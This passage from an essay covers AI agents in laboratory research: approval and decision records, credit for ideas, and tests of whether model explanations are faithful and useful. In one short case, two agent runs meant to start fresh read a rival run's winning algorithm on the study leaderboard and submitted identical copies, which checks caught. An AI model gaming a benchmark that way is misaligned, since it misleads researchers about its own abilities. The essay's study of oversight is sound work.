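But about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the limit to 30 injections. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record and bypassed the approval process. This made little practical difference because the campaign used exactly 20 injections. Still, someone who compared the approval with the campaign record would find a limit that nobody had formally approved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of their design. A better system would let people amend an approval,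 keep both the old and new limits, and record who made the change, when and why.

### Whose idea was it?

Even a complete record of approvals may not show where an idea came from. Suppose a company announces that its language model helped discover a new enzyme system. A university group then replies that it had studied the system for years and shared its findings with the model.

Both accounts could be true. The model may have helped by adding something important to work that was already well advanced. To find out how much it added, someone would need dated records showing what the group gave the model, what the model proposed before and after that, and whether it had access to the group's findings when it made the proposal the company describes. The company's account would be much stronger if the model proposed the central idea before it had access to the findings, but most of the credit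 would belong to the group if the material it supplied already contained the idea.

The answer would affect who deserves credit and what other scientists can learn from the discovery about the model's abilities, but not whether the enzyme system exists.

In a real but simpler case that Smith dealt with, two runs that were supposed to start from scratch read an earlier run's winning algorithm on the study's own leaderboard and submitted identical copies. Smith's checks caught the copying, and Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period. If nobody had traced what the agents had read, the copies would have looked like two independent discoveries of the same algorithm.

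These records cover only what an agent received while working. They can't show whether a model learned an idea from a paper in its training data, so a laboratory that claims an idea is original should also search the literature.

### From disclosure to a decision record

Journals usually ask researchers only whether they used AI. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, *PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026) objects that the answer doesn't show which choices the AI shaped. It proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

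The objection is a good one. "We used a language model for data analysis" could mean that the model fixed a typo in a script or that it chose which three readings to exclude. Only the second is likely to matter to a referee, and a reader can't tell from the disclosure which one happened.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that found journals' disclosure rules had done little to reduce undisclosed AI-assisted writing. A researcher who ignores those rules could also invent a decision record just before submission. The paper therefore recommends capturing provenance when an instrument or program produces the data, which makes records harder to invent later.

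The main argument against Trattner's proposal is the amount of work it requires, which depends heavily on what people have to write. The three beamline sessions contained 1,633 decisions. Explaining them all at one minute each would take about 27 hours, and the experiments lasted only a little over 50 hours. But the scientist asked for only 23 changes to the running experiment, such as a new objective or search area, and explaining those at five minutes each would take less than two hours.

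A full log can also expose unpublished ideas or security details, and Luthra and colleagues release their complete audit data only on request and subject to the facility's security policy. The log shows who made which mistakes, too. Kalinin and colleagues suggest replacing operators' names with pseudonyms in shared data, which protects the operators while still showing when the same person made several choices.

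A short record may omit a decision that later turns out to matter, because an agent or a researcher has to choose what goes in it. The software should therefore log every decision automatically, while people add reasons only for certain kinds, such as excluding data, changing the objective, stopping early or raising an approved limit. A referee would read the short record first and could ask for the full log of a particular decision if a result depended on it.

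## How is an explanation tested, and what does it say about nature?

A decision record can include an agent's explanation that no one has checked. Before relying on that explanation, researchers need to know whether it accurately describes how the agent made its decision, whether it helps a scientist decide what to do, and whether it reveals anything about nature. These questions need separate tests because an explanation can pass one and fail the others.

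### Deleting the supposed cause

The most direct test of faithfulness is to delete the supposed cause and see whether the choice changes. If an explanation attributes the choice to two readings, a researcher should also delete two readings it ranks as unimportant. Otherwise, an agent that changes its choice whenever any data are missing would seem to confirm every explanation.

Deletion can also produce inputs unlike any the agent encountered in training, as blurred patches did for game-playing agents. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain to avoid this problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as retraining the model with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest.

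But retraining an agent without a feature shows whether that feature contains information the others lack, while deleting the feature from the original agent shows whether that agent depended on it. Suppose an agent relies on one thermometer and ignores a second that gives the same readings. Deleting the first ruins the agent's choices, so the explanation "it used the first thermometer" is correct. If the agent is retrained without the first thermometer, it uses the second and chooses just as well, so the correct explanation appears to fail.

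### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a saliency map explains what the network learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

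Two common methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces an output back to the pixels, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. A map that outlines a bird may therefore show where the bird is without showing why the network called it a bird.

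Some failures were hard to see. With another method, integrated gradients, the bird was still recognisable in the map after much of the network had become random. But the new map mixed up which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, and its correlation with the original map had fallen to about zero.

The choice of images also affects whether a method passes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the check. A laboratory should therefore run the check on its own kind of data before accepting or rejecting a method.

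Passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on what the model learned, because a program that used the model's weights to generate random colours would also pass.

### Planting a known cause

A stricter test uses data for which researchers know the right explanation because they built it into the data. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) labelled molecules as binding to a protein only if they contained certain fragments. One rule required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. A neural network scored 0.995 at separating the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the same scale, the attributions scored only 0.7 at identifying the atoms in the rule.

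Low attribution scores could mean either that the attribution method was wrong about the network or that the network had never learned the rule. Tests on altered molecules settled the question. For every rule with low attribution scores, at least one molecule broke the rule, yet the network still predicted that it would bind. The low scores were therefore a useful warning that the network had found another way to get nearly all the answers right.

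Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, also found that accurate models may miss a planted rule. Many false attributions arose because some fragments tend to occur together in molecules, so a fragment that didn't matter was credited with the effect of one that did. Adding inactive molecules with matching fragments to the data reduced the opposite error, in which the attributions missed a fragment that mattered.

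Familiar tasks can make an explanation look better than it is. Kim and colleagues found this when they tested their explanation system, FAX, on three standard tabular datasets. If a classifier is usually right, an observer who knows the subject can predict its answers without learning anything from the explanation. A fair test should include cases where the model is wrong.

An explanation method that finds planted causes can probably find others of the same kind, but the causes in a real campaign may be subtler, and nobody knows what they are. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) instead compares attributions with the geometry of the binding site and with notes that experts made before the modelling. Agreement is good evidence that the model has learned some chemistry, but disagreement could mean either that the explanation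 is wrong or that it faithfully describes a bad model.

### When methods disagree

Researchers often apply several explanation methods to one decision and get different answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted.

Some of these disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions. Suppose a model calculates

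score = 2*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂

and the current inputs are *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 10. The gradient measures how much the score changes when an input increases by one unit, which is 2 for *x*₁ and 0.1 for *x*₂. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the amount that each input contributes to the score, which is 0.2 for *x*₁ and 1.0 for *x*₂. So *x*₁ is more important by one method and *x*₂ by the other, and both are right. A chemist deciding which setting to adjust next wants the first answer, while one asking why this score was high wants the second.

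The results from Krishna and colleagues fit this account. On data about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with a smoothed version of itself, as did gradient times input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

Agreement between methods can also be high by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the five most important features chosen by each method, but this dataset has only seven features, so two methods that picked five at random would share about 71% of their choices on average. On news articles, which offer far more words to choose from, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

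In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 people from universities and companies. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. It would be better to state the question precisely and then test the answers on the agent itself.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are right, since they may share a flaw. They may also agree because the model was trained to make them agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this, with an adjustable setting that controls how much they agree. This gives users more consistent explanations, but agreement produced by training isn't independent evidence that the explanations are right.

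### Does the explanation help anyone decide?

People can see a correct explanation and still make the wrong decision. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a model on pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. Attribution methods could reveal that the model relied on the background. But people who saw the attributions didn't reject this model as firmly as they rejected models with other faults.

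Experts can have the same trouble. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misunderstood common explanation tools and couldn't use them effectively to find faults in models. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that a supposedly readable model can make people worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes. A laboratory therefore can't assume that explanations will help scientists catch more errors.

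These people were not choosing experiments, and evidence from laboratories is much thinner. For instance, the exosuit study only simulated its user. Da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, worry that oversight in automated laboratories could become a formality. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people to watch for rare, serious failures while taking away the routine work that taught them how to handle one. Young scientists in a self-driving laboratory might never learn how an instrument behaves when something is slightly off.

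The worry is reasonable, but da Silva and colleagues offer little evidence that the problem has already occurred. They mostly cite surveys of attitudes. In one, AI use among researchers rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about invented answers rose from 51% to 64%. These figures don't show whether the researchers catch errors. One of their examples of successful oversight also looks doubtful, because its reference has the same lead authors and almost the same title as the A-Lab paper they criticise.

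A laboratory could measure oversight by mixing known bad proposals with good ones and counting how many a scientist rejects. Suppose she reviews 100 proposals, with these invented results:

| | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 6 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 87 of 100 |
| With explanations | 3 of 10 | 88 of 90 | 91 of 100 |

Explanations improve the result in the last column, but she now accepts seven bad proposals instead of four, because a fluent reason makes her more willing to accept any proposal. If a bad proposal can destroy an irreplaceable sample, the laboratory was better off without the explanations. A user study should therefore report how people respond to wrong advice separately from their overall accuracy.

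### Do explanations improve forecasts?

A useful explanation of a planned experiment should help someone predict the result. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models as the forecasters. An agent explained why a planned change to a machine-learning model should affect its performance. A forecaster then predicted the effect from a description of the experiment alone, from the description and the agent's explanation of that experiment, or from the description and an explanation borrowed from another experiment.

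They did this for 336 cases in three settings and found no confirmed overall benefit. In one setting, the models predicted whether chemicals would be active in 12 toxicity tests, and the forecaster predicted how much a change would alter a model's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecaster's information | Average error | Average gap between two forecasts of the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0206 | 0.0100 |
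| With its own explanation | 0.0204 | 0.0036 |
| With a borrowed explanation | 0.0202 | 0.0041 |

Explanations made the forecasts far more consistent but hardly more accurate. A scientist who asked the forecaster twice and got nearly the same answer might reasonably, but wrongly, take the agreement as evidence of accuracy. With a smaller forecaster, explanations again made the forecasts more consistent, but the average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202.

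The borrowed explanations were often quite relevant, so they were hard to outperform. In this setting, they came from a case with the same toxicity test and the same planned change, and in 27 of 36 such pairs the change had an effect in the same direction. Their relevance does not explain the poor result in the comparison with the plain description.

Ning and colleagues also checked that the forecaster could use a good explanation. They made 40 artificial tasks and planned to add squared terms to each model, which help if the underlying relationship is curved. A true note about the relationship's shape reduced the average error from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8. A false note raised it to 8.2, so the forecaster relied on wrong explanations too.

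The true note contained something that the description left out. The agents' own explanations probably didn't, because a model from the same family as the forecaster wrote them from much the same information. Many were also very general. In another setting, 109 of the 111 explanations that predicted a direction predicted an improvement. They were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for always predicting an improvement.

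These experiments were all computational and had no human forecasters, so an explanation might be more useful to a chemist, or less. But the design would transfer easily to a laboratory, where scientists could forecast the results of planned experiments with and without the agent's reasons, then compare their errors.

### Two accurate models with opposite explanations

A faithful explanation can still be wrong about nature, as the robot scientist Adam's was about one yeast gene. Suppose a laboratory makes thin films and wants to know why some have more defects. In its records, warm days were also humid. Each extra degree above 20 °C came with two extra points of humidity above 40%. Two models fit the records:

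Model A: defects = 10 + 3(*T* − 20) + 0.5(*H* − 40)

Model B: defects = 10 + 1(*T* − 20) + 1.5(*H* − 40)

On a day at 25 °C and 50% humidity, Models A and B both predict 30 defects, 20 more than at the baseline of 20 °C and 40% humidity. Temperature accounts for 15 of the extra defects in Model A and 5 in Model B, and humidity accounts for the rest.

Both explanations are exact, and each would pass any deletion test on its own model. Collecting more records or testing on unseen days won't distinguish the two models if those days follow the same pattern, because the models make identical predictions for every such day.

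The laboratory has to break the link between temperature and humidity. It can put the equipment in a chamber at 25 °C and hold the humidity at 40%:

| Conditions | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C, 50% humidity (as in the records) | 30 | 30 |
| 25 °C, 40% humidity | 25 | 15 |
| 20 °C, 50% humidity | 15 | 25 |

If the chamber run gives 16 defects and the measurement error is about 2, the result fits model B and rules out model A. A result near 30 would count against both, and might point to something else that changes with the weather, such as a poorer batch of material each summer. The laboratory also has to check the temperature during the run, because many dehumidifiers warm the air.

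### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan defines link uncertainty as a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent. The laboratory had this problem before it used the chamber. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, rather than a model's opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding nature with the model. Without that evidence, a model can show how something might work but not how it actually works.

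Sullivan compares three neural networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used people's grooming and poses. Although Sullivan considers the three networks equally opaque, scientists can learn a lot about skin cancer from the first and almost nothing about hormones from the third.

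Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. Jensen argues that a model trained on real data already has an empirical link to the world, but scientists don't know which causal mechanism produces the relationships it has found. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". Her description fits the film example better, since both models describe the recorded days correctly and only the cause is in doubt. The laboratory would run the same chamber experiment under either description.

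Opacity still matters more than Sullivan's main argument suggests. She herself recommends saliency maps for checking whether a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers can't gather evidence for the right link until they have some idea of what the model relies on.

### Right for the wrong reason

Researchers have disputed whether one model's accuracy came from the chemical information in its inputs. Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning*, predicted the yields of a common type of reaction from calculated properties of the ingredients. Their model clearly outperformed a simpler one. Chuang and Keiser objected in *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* that the study's design couldn't distinguish this model from one trained on random numbers.

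Random numbers can work because they identify each additive. If every additive appears in many reactions, a model can learn that the additive labelled 0.37 usually lowers the yield, without any information about its chemistry. An explanation of the chemical model might therefore rank some electronic property as important when the model was only using it to identify the additive.

Random numbers assigned to an additive only label it, so they don't help a model predict yields for additives missing from its training data. In *Response to Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"*, Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues reported that the model trained on chemical properties did significantly better than the random-number models on reactions outside the training data. This supports their claim that the model had learned some chemistry, but it doesn't show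 that each property ranked as important affects the yield.

A model may predict a molecule's activity by inferring which chemist published it. Blevins and Quigley (2025) named their study, *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. They trained a classifier to predict which of 1,815 authors had published a molecule from its structure alone. The right author was among its top five guesses 60% of the time. They then built a second model that received only these guesses and the name of the target protein. It predicted whether a molecule would be active about as well as a simple model that was given the structure.

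This works because chemists have favourite targets and favourite kinds of molecule. The result proves that the shortcut exists, but not that any other model relies on it. Researchers can check whether a model does by testing it on molecules from authors absent from the training data, as Blevins and Quigley recommend. *Clever Materials* (2026) looks for similar shortcuts in five materials science tasks, including predicting battery capacity and solar cell efficiency, by checking whether predicted authors, journals and publication years are enough to predict a material's properties.

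### From an important feature to a tested claim

In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2024), Gianmarco Mengaldo argues that explaining a model can lead to new science. He calls the data that the model relies on the "machine view". Experts have more reason to trust the model if this view matches what they know. If it differs, they can ask why those data are useful, and the answer may be a new hypothesis.

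Mengaldo requires that an explanation be accurate, that other people can reproduce it, and that scientists can connect it to what they already know. He also assumes that the model has learned causes and not just correlations, and admits that otherwise it could lead scientists to pursue the wrong answer. This is a big assumption, because scientists are usually trying to find out whether it is true. Models A and B could both meet his three requirements, but at most one could be right about the films.

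His two worked examples also agreed with existing knowledge. One network diagnosed a heart condition from the same feature of the heartbeat that doctors use, and the other predicted heatwaves mainly from rising temperatures. These examples show that an explanation can recover what experts already know, but they do not yet show that it can lead to a discovery.

Even so, Mengaldo is right that a surprising explanation is worth following up. Suppose a model predicts that a group of molecules will block an enzyme, and the explanation highlights a fragment that no chemist would have picked. The fragment may bind to the enzyme in a new way, or it may just be common in molecules made by a laboratory that studies this enzyme. An explanation can suggest a hypothesis or reveal an error, but the chemist can't tell which from the explanation alone.

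To confirm that the fragment matters, she needs a new test. She can make pairs of molecules that differ only in that fragment, write down which molecule in each pair should block the enzyme better, and then measure them all. She can't use the measurements that trained the model, because the hypothesis came from them. If the new results match her predictions, they support the claim about the fragment, even if the explanation that suggested it turns out to be wrong about the model.
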